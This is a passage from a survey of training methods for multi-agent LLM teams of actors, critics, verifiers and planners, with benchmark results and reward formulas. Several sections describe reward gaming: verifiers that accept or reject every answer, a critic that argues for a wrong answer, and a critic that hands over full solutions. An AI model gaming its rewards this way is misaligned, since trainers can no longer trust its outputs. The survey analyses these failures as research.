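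Training clearly failed for Gemma-2 on MMLU, where accuracy fell by almost seven points. The trained actor causes most of this loss, since it does nearly as badly with an untrained critic. A second training pass helped in nine combinations and hurt in six, and Estornell and colleagues hold out a set of questions to check whether further training does harm.

The untrained debate has a different structure from the actor-critic discussion, so the gap between the table's first column and the others reflects differences in both training and workflow. On BoolQ, the trained actor's first answer, before any comment, was already more accurate than the baselines' first answers, so some of the improvement comes from the actor answering better on its own, not from the conversation.

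The runs with one trained role partly test how specialists cope with new partners. Paired with an untrained critic, the trained actor still beat the untrained debate in 14 of the 15 combinations, which suggests that its skill does not depend on conventions shared only with its own critic. The runs with only the critic trained are a weaker test, because the critic learned alongside an untrained actor. They do show that the critic can matter, since with Mistral on BBH the trained critic alone accounts for almost the whole gain from one pass.

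Estornell and colleagues found that untrained critics are too agreeable. In their examples, an untrained critic usually tells a mistaken actor that its response is correct and adds a detail or two. Trained critics disagree more readily and at greater length, but their arguments are not always sound. In one puzzle about a chain of swaps, the actor concludes that Gertrude ends up with a white present. The trained critic accepts that she swapped for the white present, but argues that the answer is the brown one because she had held it earlier. The actor is wrong in every printed example, so we can't tell from them how often a trained critic persuades an actor to abandon a correct answer.

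The paper also had GPT-4o judge the reasoning in 500 discussions per team, all of which had ended in the right answer. After one pass of training, the judged accuracy of the reasoning was higher in 12 of the 15 combinations, and for Mistral on BBH it rose from 53.8% to 81.8%. For Llama-3 on BBH it fell from 61.0% before training to 57.5% after one pass and 51.9% after two. The margins of error are five to six points, so the first drop may be chance. After two passes, that team reached more right answers than the untrained debate, but its reasoning for them was probably worse.

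### Drawing both messages from the model itself

*Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection* (Yuan and Xie, 2025) presents DPSDP, a method that trains an actor and a critic on pairs the models sample themselves, without steering. DPSDP adapts an older algorithm, Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, which works backwards through a conversation. The algorithm first learns the best last message, then keeps that fixed while it learns the best message before it, and so on back to the start. When it reaches the critic's comment, it can therefore take into account how well the trained actor will use that comment.

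The team earns a point each time the actor gives a right answer. Yuan and Xie prove a bound on how far the trained team $\hat\pi$ can fall short of the best possible team $\pi^\star$:

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) = O\big(H\sqrt{C_S\, C_A\, \varepsilon_{\text{stat}}}\big)$$

Here $J$ is the expected number of right answers in a conversation, $H$ is the number of messages, and $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the error in learning from the sampled pairs. $C_S$ measures how much more often the best team reaches some history than the starting team does. $C_A$ is a similar ratio for single messages, comparing the policies training could produce with the starting model. Both ratios can be enormous for free text, so the guarantee is useful only if the starting model already writes good messages fairly often.

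The practical version covers three messages: an answer, a comment and a revised answer. For each problem, the models produce one conversation, then write eight alternative messages at each of its three points. The first answer is scored on whether it is correct, regardless of what happens later. A comment is scored on whether the starting actor answers correctly after reading it, and a revised answer is scored on whether it is correct. Each point yields at most one preference pair.

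The starting models supply every score, so all the pairs are ready at once and the backward order is no longer needed. Yuan and Xie tested this shortcut with Llama-3.1 on a smaller dataset. The team reached 54.2% on MATH 500, a set of 500 competition problems, when they trained step by step and had the improved actor score the comments. It reached 55.2% with the shortcut, a difference of five problems, so using the starting models' scores did not visibly reduce accuracy.

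DPSDP also shortens the history that the agents see. Both roles see only the question and the latest answer, and the actor also sees the comment on that answer. A team trained on one revision can then make several. With Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter model, the team gives five answers in turn and takes a vote. The vote scored 63.2% on MATH 500, compared with 58.2% for the first answer alone and 57.2% for the same vote before preference training. It scored 62.6% when the agents saw the full history.

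Voting explains much of MALT's result but less of the result here. A vote over five independent first answers from the same trained actor reached only 59.2%. But on the easier GSM8K problems, the two kinds of vote scored almost the same, at 89.1% and 88.9%.

Most of the benefit comes from the first revision, which corrected 7.8% of the answers and turned 4.0% from right to wrong. The next three revisions together raised accuracy by 1.2 points. Accuracy then fell by 1.4 points over the last five of the ten revisions. In four of those five, Yuan and Xie's figures show more new errors than corrections, although they write that corrections consistently outnumber new errors. A team trained on one revision seems to have little to gain from ten revisions.

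They also tested whether a shared history matters by building the pairs from whole sampled conversations instead, so two comments in a pair could reply to different answers.

| Base model and benchmark | Pairs from whole conversations | Pairs with a shared history |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral, MATH 500 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| Ministral, GSM8K | 89.5 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1, MATH 500 | 57.6 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1, GSM8K | 88.3 | 88.4 |

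The largest gap is eight problems out of 500. A related baseline, which also takes its pairs from whole right and wrong conversations, did worse, at 58.8% on MATH 500 with Ministral. The case for a shared history is good in principle, but these experiments support it only weakly, at least for conversations of three messages, where the histories have less room to differ than in longer ones.

### Searching a tree of turns

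A full tree like MALT's grows too fast for long exchanges. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *OPTIMA*, grow one only where it looks promising. One model plays both agents, and each conversation gets a score for its result, its length and its readability:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda_{\text{token}}\, R_{\text{token}} + \lambda_{\text{loss}}\,\frac{1}{R_{\text{loss}}}$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ scores the final answer. $R_{\text{token}}$ is the length of the conversation relative to the longest one sampled for the same question. $R_{\text{loss}}$ is high when the original model assigns the text a low probability, so the last term favours ordinary language and discourages the agents from inventing a code to save words. The two $\lambda$ values set the weights on length and readability.

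Each node of the tree is one turn. The search excludes the last two levels, where a change can make little difference, and turns that nearly repeat one it has already explored. It then randomly picks one of the ten highest-scoring remaining turns, with higher scores more likely to be chosen. From that turn, it generates three new conversations through to the end and updates the value of each earlier turn to the average of its children's values. Repeating this eight times produces 24 conversations.

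Two turns can form a pair if they follow the same history, the better one scores above a minimum, and the gap between their scores is large enough. The minimum excludes pairs in which even the better turn usually fails. Chen and colleagues then keep the half of these pairs whose better turns score highest. Both turns in a pair can therefore lead to the right answer, one in fewer words than the other.

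The experiments compare three kinds of training, each repeated over several iterations: supervised fine-tuning on the best conversations, DPO on preference pairs, and alternating between the two. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, each of two agents holds half of the documents, so neither can answer alone. The score is F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. In MATH, one agent solves the problem and the other criticises the solution.

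| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA (F1) | Tokens | MATH (% correct) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained debate | 25.9 | 544 | 29.8 | 1,518 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.4 | 61 | 30.1 | 830 |
| DPO on pairs | 66.1 | 36 | 30.4 | 273 |
| Both in alternation | 74.2 | 55 | 29.3 | 488 |

The gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA is very large, but some of it may come from learning to give short answers, because extra words lower F1. On MATH, training made the conversations much shorter and left accuracy unchanged. Voting over eight samples from a single untrained model gave higher accuracy on MATH, at 35.7%, but used 2,601 tokens.

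Training on the pairs with DPO did not score higher overall than supervised fine-tuning on good conversations. DPO scored lower on all four tasks that split information between the agents, and the two methods were close on most of the debate tasks. DPO used fewer tokens on six of the eight tasks, so the comparison between turns mainly taught the agents in this system to be brief.

### Judging each agent's own output

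All of these methods tie a message's value to what the partner does next. The alternative is to judge each output by itself. DPSDP already does this for the actor's first answer, and Yuan and Xie give sensible reasons for it. A perfect partner would repair any wrong answer, so the only difference left between two first answers would be whether each was right. Later revisions also rarely change whether an answer is correct.

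Yuan and Xie also tried a critic that doesn't write comments. It estimates the probability that an answer is right and sends the actor one of two fixed messages, one approving and one warning of an error. It learns only from whether the answers are correct, not from what the actor does with its verdict. With Ministral, it did almost as well as the critic that writes comments on MATH 500 (62.0% against 63.2%) and slightly better on GSM8K (90.4% against 89.1%). They suspect that the written critiques overanalyse easy problems.

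*Mars-PO* (Lou, Wang and An, 2024) compares solutions that models write without any conversation between them. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math and Llama-3.1, each write 30 or 40 solutions to every training problem. The correct solutions from all three go into one pool, and a 72-billion-parameter reward model picks the best of them. Each model is then trained to prefer these to its own wrong solutions.

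After three iterations of training on pooled solutions, Llama-3.1 rose from 50.38% to 57.82% on MATH, DeepSeek-Math from 51.76% to 54.06%, and Qwen2.5-Math, the strongest of the three, from 83.36% to 83.65%. When each model learned only from its own right and wrong solutions, accuracy fell, to 42.48% for Llama-3.1 and 72.24% for Qwen2.5-Math. Lou and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, as MALT does for its generator. Other models wrote many of the pooled solutions, and a large reward model selected them, but the experiments do not separate the effects of these two differences. The three models also compete at the same task, so it is easy to judge each answer on its own, but this gives no guidance on judging a message whose whole purpose is to help another agent.

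*Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that books hotels and trains using three agents based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first decides what the user is asking about, the second extracts details such as the destination, and the third writes the reply. Each agent learns by supervised fine-tuning and then by DPO on its own errors from a separate set of conversations. The first two agents' outputs have a fixed format, so their errors are easy to detect without waiting for the reply.

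DPO raised the share of conversations in which the system supplied everything the user asked for from 75.4% to 82.8%. The preference stage used conversations that were not used in the first stage, so part of this gain may come from the extra data.

The most useful finding from Feng and colleagues is that a set of preference pairs can do harm even when every pair ranks its two outputs correctly. The first agent made most of its mistakes on hotels and trains, where it named another topic. In the resulting pairs, the preferred output was usually "hotel" or "train", and the rejected one was usually "attraction", "restaurant" or "taxi". The agent learned to avoid those three words, and success fell from 83.2% to 71.0% on attractions and from 85.1% to 73.3% on taxis. Feng and colleagues fixed this by generating more errors, so that the rejected outputs covered the topics in the same proportions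 as the original training data. Success then recovered to 83.7% on attractions and 86.0% on taxis.

### Can a model learn from a message it could not have written?

Steering relies on information the model will not have when it works on a new question. The steered actor is told to give and justify a certain answer, so it works backwards from that answer. A model trained on such messages might learn to sound sure of an answer without learning how to find one.

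The value test in ACC-Collab does little to prevent this because, as with MALT's verifier, a comment that states the right answer can score well even if its argument is poor.

Estornell and colleagues defend steering as a practical way to get good messages on questions where the model rarely produces one, with less computation than mass sampling. They want the steered text to differ enough from the ordinary text to change the model, but not so much that the model struggles to learn it, and they find that changing the prompt achieves this. Their argument is reasonable, but they report no team trained on unsteered pairs, so the paper cannot show how much steering helps or hurts. The objection to steering also applies less to pairs in which the ordinary message wins, because the model wrote that message without help.

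The results give the objection some support. In BoolQ, the passage contains the evidence, so a model can learn to look for what a steered message points to. MMLU depends more on whether the model already knows the relevant facts. One pass of training raised BoolQ scores by 7.6 to 8.1 points for all three models, but changed MMLU scores by +0.9, +4.8 and −6.8. The only model that lost points was the smallest, which probably knows the fewest facts. However, a second pass raised Llama-3 and Mistral well above their untrained MMLU scores, which would be surprising if steering taught only confidence.

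The trained critics' wording is more worrying. On a question about rocks, the critic opens with "Sure! Here are two brief details supporting the correct answer" and then defends the actor's wrong choice. Nobody in the conversation had asked for two details, so the opening reads like a reply to a steering prompt. This suggests that the critic learned to argue for a given answer without first checking it.

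Other methods also depend on outside help. Before DPSDP starts, the actor and critic go through supervised fine-tuning on 381,000 examples, using feedback and corrected answers written by much larger models. When Yuan and Xie skipped this stage, Ministral's five-answer vote beat its first answer by only 1.2 points on MATH 500, compared with 5.0 points when they kept it. In Mars-PO, the help comes from the stronger models in the pool, and the weaker models gained the most.

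This fits the bound for DPSDP, which guarantees little when the starting model almost never writes the messages that the best team would use. Producing those messages then takes help from the known answer, a larger model or a better teammate. Optima uses less help, only prompting the untrained model to try different formats, such as lists or JSON, and training it on its own best conversations before the search begins. That was enough for the large gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA, probably because the model could already pass on a fact and mainly had to learn to do so reliably and in few words.

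## How can a verifier or critic be scored on its own work?

MALT's verifier and ACC-Collab's critic learned from what their partners did next. A message earned credit if the team then reached the right answer, even when the message was false. To score the message itself, the trainer has to decide what makes a message good. It could be a true verdict, which calls a right answer right or a wrong answer wrong, or helpful feedback, which leads the agent reading it to do better than it would have otherwise.

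An example from *RL Tango* (2025) shows that a verifier can reach the right verdict and still give wrong comments. The problem is to count the integers $n$ for which the square root of $(\log n^2 - (\log n)^2)/(\log n - 3)$ is a real number, with logarithms to base 10. The right answer is 901, counting $n = 1$ and every $n$ from 100 to 999. The generator answers 1,000. The verifier goes through all 17 steps, correctly finds that the generator has the wrong sign on two intervals, and returns the correct verdict, "incorrect". But its comments leave out $n = 1$ and $n = 100$ and give the count as 899, so a refiner that trusted them would replace one wrong answer with another.

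A comment can also be true but of little use, like the bare remark in the coat example that the second discount is wrong.

Human raters can judge a critique's truth and usefulness together. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), for example, learned to criticise code from people's preferences between critiques. The methods below replace the raters with automatic checks. Verdicts are easy to check when the trainer knows the right answer, but the trainer can find out whether feedback helps only by letting another agent read it and finish the task.

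### Training a verifier on true verdicts

*RL Tango* trains a generator and a verifier in alternation, with one verifier update after every three generator updates. The verifier reads a question and a step-by-step solution. It writes a short analysis of each step, labels the step "correct" or "incorrect", and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. Its reward is

$$r_v = \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict matches the known correctness}] + 0.8\, r_{\text{format}}$$

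The format score $r_{\text{format}}$ starts at 1 and falls if, for example, the verifier skips a step. Nobody checks the labels on single steps.

Those unchecked labels then help to train the generator. If a solution has $K$ steps, step $k$ gets a score $s_k$ of $1/K$ when the verifier calls it correct and $-1/K$ when it doesn't. The generator's advantage at token $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{A}^{\text{out}} + \alpha \sum_{k:\, I(k)\ge t}\frac{s_k - \operatorname{mean}(s)}{\operatorname{std}(s)}$$

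Here $\hat{A}^{\text{out}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage for the final answer, $I(k)$ is the position of the last token in step $k$, and the mean and standard deviation cover all steps of all solutions in the group. The sum runs over the current step and every later one.

Suppose the verifier labels four steps correct, correct, incorrect and incorrect, and the group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/4. The normalised scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Summing the scores from each step to the end gives 0, −1, −2 and −1. The first incorrect step gets the largest penalty, as it should, but the correct step before it is also penalised because of the incorrect steps that follow.

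Under GRPO, the weight $\alpha$ starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001. The step labels therefore guide the generator mainly early in training, and the known answer guides it later. This should limit the damage if the generator learns to exploit the verifier.

The generator starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the verifier from Qwen2.5-7B, which is worse at maths. The generator is first trained to imitate solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the verifier is trained for 40 updates before its labels are used to train the generator. At test time, the generator answers without the verifier. The table shows the generator's accuracy when trained with and without the verifier, under GRPO and two other policy-gradient methods that compute advantages differently.

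| Training | Average of five maths benchmarks | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | Average of four non-maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0 | 74.6 | 10.0 | 57.6 |
| GRPO with verifier | 46.1 | 81.4 | 20.0 | 61.1 |
| RLOO | 37.2 | 74.0 | 10.0 | 57.4 |
| RLOO with verifier | 46.7 | 80.8 | 16.7 | 61.8 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.1 | 73.2 | 10.0 | 57.0 |
| REINFORCE++ with verifier | 46.9 | 81.6 | 23.3 | 61.6 |

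The paper highlights that accuracy doubles on AIME 2025, a hard competition, but this is only a rise from three right answers to six out of 30. The gain on MATH-500 is much more convincing because it is 34 problems out of 500 under GRPO and about as large under the other two methods. All six runs had 200 generator updates, and those with a verifier used additional compute to generate its outputs and update it. However, the GRPO run with a verifier matched plain GRPO's final accuracy after only 60 generator updates, so it would probably stay ahead if both runs used the same compute.

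Training also made the verifier better at finding errors. On ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which people have marked the reasoning errors, its average F1 score was 43.9, compared with 32.6 for a prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 52.7 for a prompted Llama with 70 billion parameters. The best competing reward model of similar size scored 42.1, doing much better than the verifier on the easiest problems (70.8 against 53.1 on GSM8K) and much worse on the hardest. Since training never scored the step labels, this is decent evidence that rewarding correct verdicts also teaches a verifier to locate errors, presumably because checking the steps properly is a good way to reach a correct verdict.

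One ablation used a generator and a verifier, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on the toy task of joining the last letters of a list of words, where a program can label every step. With the verifier frozen, the generator made no progress for the first 20 updates and finished below plain GRPO, so a poor verifier was worse than none. With the generator frozen, the verifier soon stopped improving. Training both produced the best generator and the best verifier, though the paper reports these results only as curves.

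### When accepting every answer pays

Scoring a verifier by how often its verdicts are correct can reward it for accepting everything. If 90% of the answers are right, a verifier that accepts them all scores 0.9. One that catches 80% of the wrong answers but also rejects 12% of the right ones scores only 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.872, even though the first verifier catches no errors. With this mix of answers, a verifier outscores blind acceptance only if the percentage of wrong answers it rejects is more than nine times the percentage of right answers it rejects.

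GRPO makes it hard for a verifier that accepts every answer to learn to reject wrong ones. All its verdicts on a given answer get the same score, so it learns nothing from the wrong answers it accepts.

*RL Tango* reports the opposite problem. Early in training, the generator got most problems wrong, and the verifier quickly began calling every solution incorrect. To counter this, the method weights the verifier's advantages for right and wrong solutions separately, each in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of solutions of that kind. With 90 right solutions and 10 wrong ones, each wrong solution counts three times as much as a right one, so the right solutions outweigh the wrong ones by 3 to 1 in total instead of 9 to 1. The paper gives no figures comparing training with and without these weights.

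Another remedy is to change which answers the verifier sees. In *MarsRL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) have a solver write eight solutions to each problem and pass two of them to the verifier. They tried choosing the two at random, choosing equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, and choosing wrong ones first. Wrong-first sampling gave the most accurate team and the best error detection, and equal numbers came second for team accuracy. This is somewhat surprising, because a verifier that sees mostly wrong answers is rewarded for rejecting everything. The result may depend on how strong the solver is, since a strong solver writes few wrong solutions and even wrong-first sampling will then pass on many right ones.

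*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) filters the questions instead. It samples eight solutions per question and drops the question if all eight are right or all eight are wrong. Every remaining question has both right and wrong solutions, but the split can still be seven to one.

A verifier that accepts every solution is easier to penalize in testing than in training. On ProcessBench, such a verifier gets an F1 score of 0 because it misjudges every flawed solution.

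### Separate rewards for a solver, a verifier and a corrector

*MarsRL* is one of the larger training experiments on role-specific rewards, with one 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model playing all three roles. The solver answers, the verifier reports any errors, and the corrector (called the refiner in MALT) revises the answer. In training, the verifier and corrector get up to two turns each, and the run stops early if the verifier finds no error.

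The solver and the corrector each get a positive reward if their own answer is right and a negative one if it is wrong. The verifier's reward is positive if its verdict is correct and negative if not, whatever the corrector does next.

Liu and colleagues chose these rules because a shared reward can credit the verifier for a false alarm that the corrector ignores. They did not train a version with one shared reward, so their results cannot show how much the separate rewards contributed.

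They did vary which roles' outputs the model trained on. The table gives percentage accuracy on AIME 2025 and the harder BeyondAIME, averaged over 32 runs.

| Outputs used in training | AIME 2025, solver alone | AIME 2025, team | BeyondAIME, solver alone | BeyondAIME, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 85.6 | 64.9 | 63.3 |
| Solver's | 89.5 | 90.8 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| Verifier's and corrector's | 90.4 | 91.7 | 69.0 | 71.1 |
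| All | 91.1 | 93.3 | 70.2 | 73.8 |

The paper's abstract reports a rise from 86.5% to 93.3% on AIME 2025, which compares the untrained solver alone with the trained team. The trained team scores 7.7 points higher than the untrained team on AIME 2025 and 10.5 points higher on BeyondAIME. Before training, the verifier and corrector made the solver's answers slightly worse. After training, the solver was better on its own, and the verifier and corrector added another 2.2 points on AIME 2025 and 3.6 on BeyondAIME.

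Oddly, the third row shows that training on the verifier's and corrector's outputs improved the solver more than training on the solver's own. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model learned to reason for longer. The verifier's and corrector's outputs grew from about 5,000 tokens to 30,000, and the solver's grew from 19,000 to 28,000 without direct training. When only the solver trained, its outputs reached about 23,000 tokens.

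Another, simpler explanation is that the model mainly became a better solver. The corrector's output is itself a solution and is rewarded for being correct, so this training included plenty of practice at solving problems. A verifier can also solve the problem itself and compare answers, which yields correct verdicts without any skill at explaining errors. Because all the roles share one set of weights, these scores don't show whether the model improved at checking or mainly at solving.

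A test with new partners gives some evidence that the verifier was really checking answers. Liu and colleagues paired the trained verifier and corrector with three solvers that had not trained with them. DeepSeek V3.1-Think, for example, improved from 86.2% to 91.2% on AIME 2025 and from 71.3% to 74.1% on BeyondAIME. Part of the improvement could come from the corrector solving the problems again, since the trained model alone scores 91.1% and 70.2%. But in three of the six pairings of solver and benchmark, the new solver already scored higher than the trained model alone, and the team still gained between 1.0 and 2.8 points. This suggests that the verifier was probably choosing fairly well which answers to send for correction.

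### Do true verdicts come with helpful feedback?

*AgentV-RL* trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a verifier, then tests both its verdicts and its feedback. The verifier makes a forward pass through each solution to check whether each step follows from the one before, and a backward pass from the final answer to check whether it meets the conditions in the question. Each pass can run Python code up to three times. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on 15,000 verification transcripts that ended in correct verdicts. GRPO follows, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one, regardless of whether the feedback is helpful.

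In one test, the verifier picks the best of 128 solutions written by an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In the other, that model revises its answer once after reading the verifier's feedback. Gaokao2023 contains maths questions from China's university entrance exam.

| Benchmark | Picking, untrained verifier | Picking, trained verifier | Revising, untrained verifier | Revising, trained verifier |
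|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.2 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| Gaokao2023 | 51.9 | 57.4 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 84.2 |

The paper's headline gain is 25.2 points for picking solutions on MATH-500, measured against another team's reward model, which scored 53.8. The trained verifier's gain over the untrained Qwen3 model is 6.6 points.

The verifier's feedback also became more helpful, although training did not reward this. On Gaokao2023, feedback from the trained verifier led to corrections in 40.3% of cases and turned a right answer wrong in 1.8%, compared with 31.2% and 3.4% for the untrained verifier. The MATH-500 figures are less reliable because the reported rates imply that the solver's initial accuracy was 43.2% with the trained verifier and 47.0% with every other verifier, although all the verifiers should have been given the same initial solutions.

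Two other things may have contributed to this improvement. The trained verifier had the two passes, the Python tool and an extra call to write suggestions, and it used an average of 8,349 tokens to check a solution, compared with 2,560 for the untrained one. The trained verifier is also much better at maths than the model it advises. If its feedback contained the finished solution, the revision test would count that as help. So verdict training seems compatible with helpful feedback, but Zhang and colleagues have not shown that the training makes the feedback helpful.

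### Scoring advice by what the reader does next

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, reward a critic directly for being helpful. Their method, Caddie, trains the critic to advise an agent during a task, such as answering a question that takes several searches. The agent's weights stay frozen.

In training, the agent works on the task up to a randomly chosen step. The critic reads everything so far and writes 16 different critiques, each with an analysis and some advice. The trainer adds each critique to a separate copy of the history and lets the agent continue to the end. Each critique's reward is the average final reward of the runs that continue from it, and GRPO compares the 16 critiques. This is a propagated reward like MALT's, but the scores don't go out of date because the critiques come from the current critic and the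 agent is frozen.

The main experiments use one continuation per critique, so a critique that works 60% of the time still scores 0 the other 40%. Using five gave smoother training curves but similar final results, probably because the noise averages out over 2,000 training steps.

At test time, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task. Both the agent and the trained critic are Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters. MuSiQue questions require several linked facts, and ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of household chores. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with standard errors of about 1.6 to 3.4 points.

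| Critic | MuSiQue, passages supplied | MuSiQue, Wikipedia search | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 23.3 | 16.1 | 20.2 |
| Kimi K3, prompted | 29.1 | 19.2 | 30.2 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | 46.9 | 21.1 | 49.7 |

The gains are very large in the first and last columns. With Wikipedia search, the trained critic's lead over a prompted Kimi K3, a larger model, is within the margin of error. A capable model can also be a poor critic. When Kimi K3 was both the agent and the prompted critic, its own advice lowered its score with supplied passages from 38.6% to 30.2%, while advice from the small trained critic raised it to 51.0%.

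The same critic also helped two agents it had not trained with. Across all three agents, it added 9.3 to 13.2 points with supplied passages and 0.8 to 6.2 points with Wikipedia search. On DeepDive, a set of web-research questions, it helped agents with opposite faults. The 4-billion-parameter agent tended to stop searching too early and benefited most from advice on what to look for. A 27-billion-parameter agent kept searching after it had enough evidence and benefited most from advice to answer.

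Another experiment shows that the helpfulness of a critic's advice, unlike the truth of a verdict, depends heavily on the agent that receives it. Polezhaev and colleagues first trained the 4-billion-parameter agent on MuSiQue, which raised its score with supplied passages from 21.6% to 49.7%. The critic that had trained with the original agent then added only 2.0 points, while a new critic trained with the improved agent added 13.9. The first critic had evidently learned to fix mistakes that the agent no longer made, so a critic may need retraining whenever its agent improves.

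### The critic that hands over the answer

A critic rewarded for being helpful can earn that reward by supplying the solution itself. MALT's verifier sometimes gave the refiner a finished answer. When Polezhaev and colleagues tried their method on step-by-step maths problems, after a few hundred training steps the critic began to write out solutions for the agent to follow, and it did so more often as training went on.

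Under this reward, the critic's best strategy is to write out a full solution whenever it can solve the problem. If the agent always copies a correct solution, the expected reward is 1, which no genuine advice can beat. Suppose four critiques earn average rewards of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the first is a complete solution. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so the solution gets an advantage of +1.39 and the best advice gets +0.28. Training therefore reinforces solving the problem about five times as strongly as advising well.

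A critic that only supplies solutions can't help with problems it can't solve, which are where a good critic would be most valuable. Polezhaev and colleagues add that success from supplying solutions is little evidence about whether the critic's guidance would transfer to other agents or tasks.

They avoid the problem mainly by choosing tasks in which the critic doesn't yet have the information needed to answer. In MuSiQue, the agent usually has to run more searches after receiving the critic's feedback. The prompt also tells the critic not to complete the task or give a full sequence of actions, but the reward doesn't enforce this rule because it penalises only malformed feedback.

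The rule doesn't always hold. In one DeepDive task, the agent had already retrieved the title of the paper it needed. The critic's advice began "Return the final answer:" and gave the title. This advice was correct and useful. When an untrained critic told the agent to keep checking, the agent ran out of budget. In a customer-service task, the critic named the exact function to call and the item number to use. In both cases the critic made the agent's next decision for it. Polezhaev and colleagues accept that the need for tools does not by itself rule out copying.

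A trainer could combine the two standards. As Polezhaev and colleagues describe it, Critique-RL (Xi and colleagues, 2026) first trains a critic to judge correctness, then rewards feedback that leads to successful revisions while preserving the accuracy of the judgements. A critic trained this way should lose reward for false alarms and for true but unhelpful remarks. But it can still fully meet both standards by rejecting a wrong answer and supplying the right one.

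## How can a planner be scored when others carry out the plan?

A critic comments after another agent has attempted the task, so the trainer can check the comment against that attempt. A plan comes before any attempt, and an outcome reward can misjudge it because the result also depends on what the executing model does. In the coat example, a planner might correctly write "take 20% off £50, then 10% off the result", but the model following the plan might slip and submit £35. Another planner might wrongly write "add the discounts and take 30% off", but a strong model might ignore this and submit the right price, £36, so the wrong plan would get the higher reward.

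Averaging a plan's score over several runs, as MALT does for critiques, reduces the effect of an occasional mistake. It doesn't help when the executor (the model that carries out the plan) is strong enough to succeed even with a bad plan, because all plans then score the same. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem and proposes crediting a plan only for what it adds to the executor's own ability.

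### Measuring what the plan adds

Their method, EAGLET, trains a planner that writes one plan before the executor starts a long task, such as a household chore in the ALFWorld simulation. The executor receives the plan with its instructions and then acts step by step. To score a plan, the trainer runs the executor once with it and once without it:

$$\hat R(p,\pi) = \begin{cases}(1+\alpha)^{\,n-m} & \text{if } r_{\text{with}} > r_{\text{without}}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

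Here $p$ is the plan, $\pi$ is the executor, and the two $r$ values are completion scores between 0 and 1. The executor takes $n$ steps without the plan and $m$ steps with it, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Si and colleagues compute this reward for every plan with two frozen executors and call the sum the executor capability gain reward. Both executors are 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The novice is the ordinary instruction-tuned version, and the expert has already been trained on such tasks with reinforcement learning. The planner also gets one point for correct formatting, which the example below leaves out.

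Suppose the novice fails a chore after 20 steps without a plan, and the expert completes it in 12.

| Plan | Novice with the plan | Expert with the plan | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | succeeds in 16 steps | succeeds in 12 steps | 2.07 |
| B | succeeds in 16 steps | fails | 2.07 |
| C | fails | succeeds in 8 steps | 0 |

Plans A and B each earn 1.2⁴, or 2.07, from the novice. Plan B also makes the expert fail, but the reward doesn't penalise harm. Plan C saves the expert four steps but earns nothing, because the expert would have succeeded anyway. Si and colleagues describe the reward as favouring plans that help executors do better in fewer steps, but the formula rewards saved steps only when the completion score also rises.

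The exponent can also produce very large rewards. If the novice wanders for 30 steps without a plan and succeeds in 10 with one, the plan's reward is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, which would dominate its GRPO group.

A plan can also get credit by luck, because each executor runs only once with the plan and once without it. An executor that succeeds half the time with or without the plan will fail without it and succeed with it in a quarter of these comparisons.

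Before reinforcement learning, the planner goes through supervised fine-tuning on plans that DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote from successful runs. At this stage, a filter drops any plan that makes either executor do worse.

The table shows how each stage changed the average score on ALFWorld, with GPT-4.1 as the executor.

| Source of the plan | Average score |
|---|---|
| No plan | 75.5 |
| GPT-4.1 itself | 79.5 |
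| Planner after supervised fine-tuning | 79.6 |
| Planner rewarded with the novice's completion score | 81.5 |
| Planner rewarded with capability gain, ignoring steps | 83.2 |
| Planner rewarded with capability gain | 84.0 |

Capability gain beats the novice's plain completion score by 2.5 points, and the step factor accounts for about 0.8 of them. The rest comes from adding the expert, comparing each run with an unaided one, or both, but the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

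The unaided run probably contributed little to the improvement. GRPO compares plans for the same task, and ALFWorld scores each attempt as a success or a failure. When the novice fails alone, as it does on roughly three-quarters of the test tasks, capability gain and plain completion reward the same plans, apart from the step factor. When an executor succeeds alone, capability gain treats every plan the same, while plain completion still penalises plans that make the executor fail. The improvement more likely came from the expert, which provides a second test of each plan.

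EAGLET's planner also helps executors it wasn't trained with. It was trained only with the two small Llama models, but it raised GPT-4.1's average score across ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) from 75.5 to 82.2, and GPT-5's from 84.5 to 88.1. The untrained Llama model gained the most, rising from 39.5 to 59.4. The gains shrink as executors get stronger but don't disappear, whereas most of the benefit from Caddie's critic disappeared once its agent had improved.

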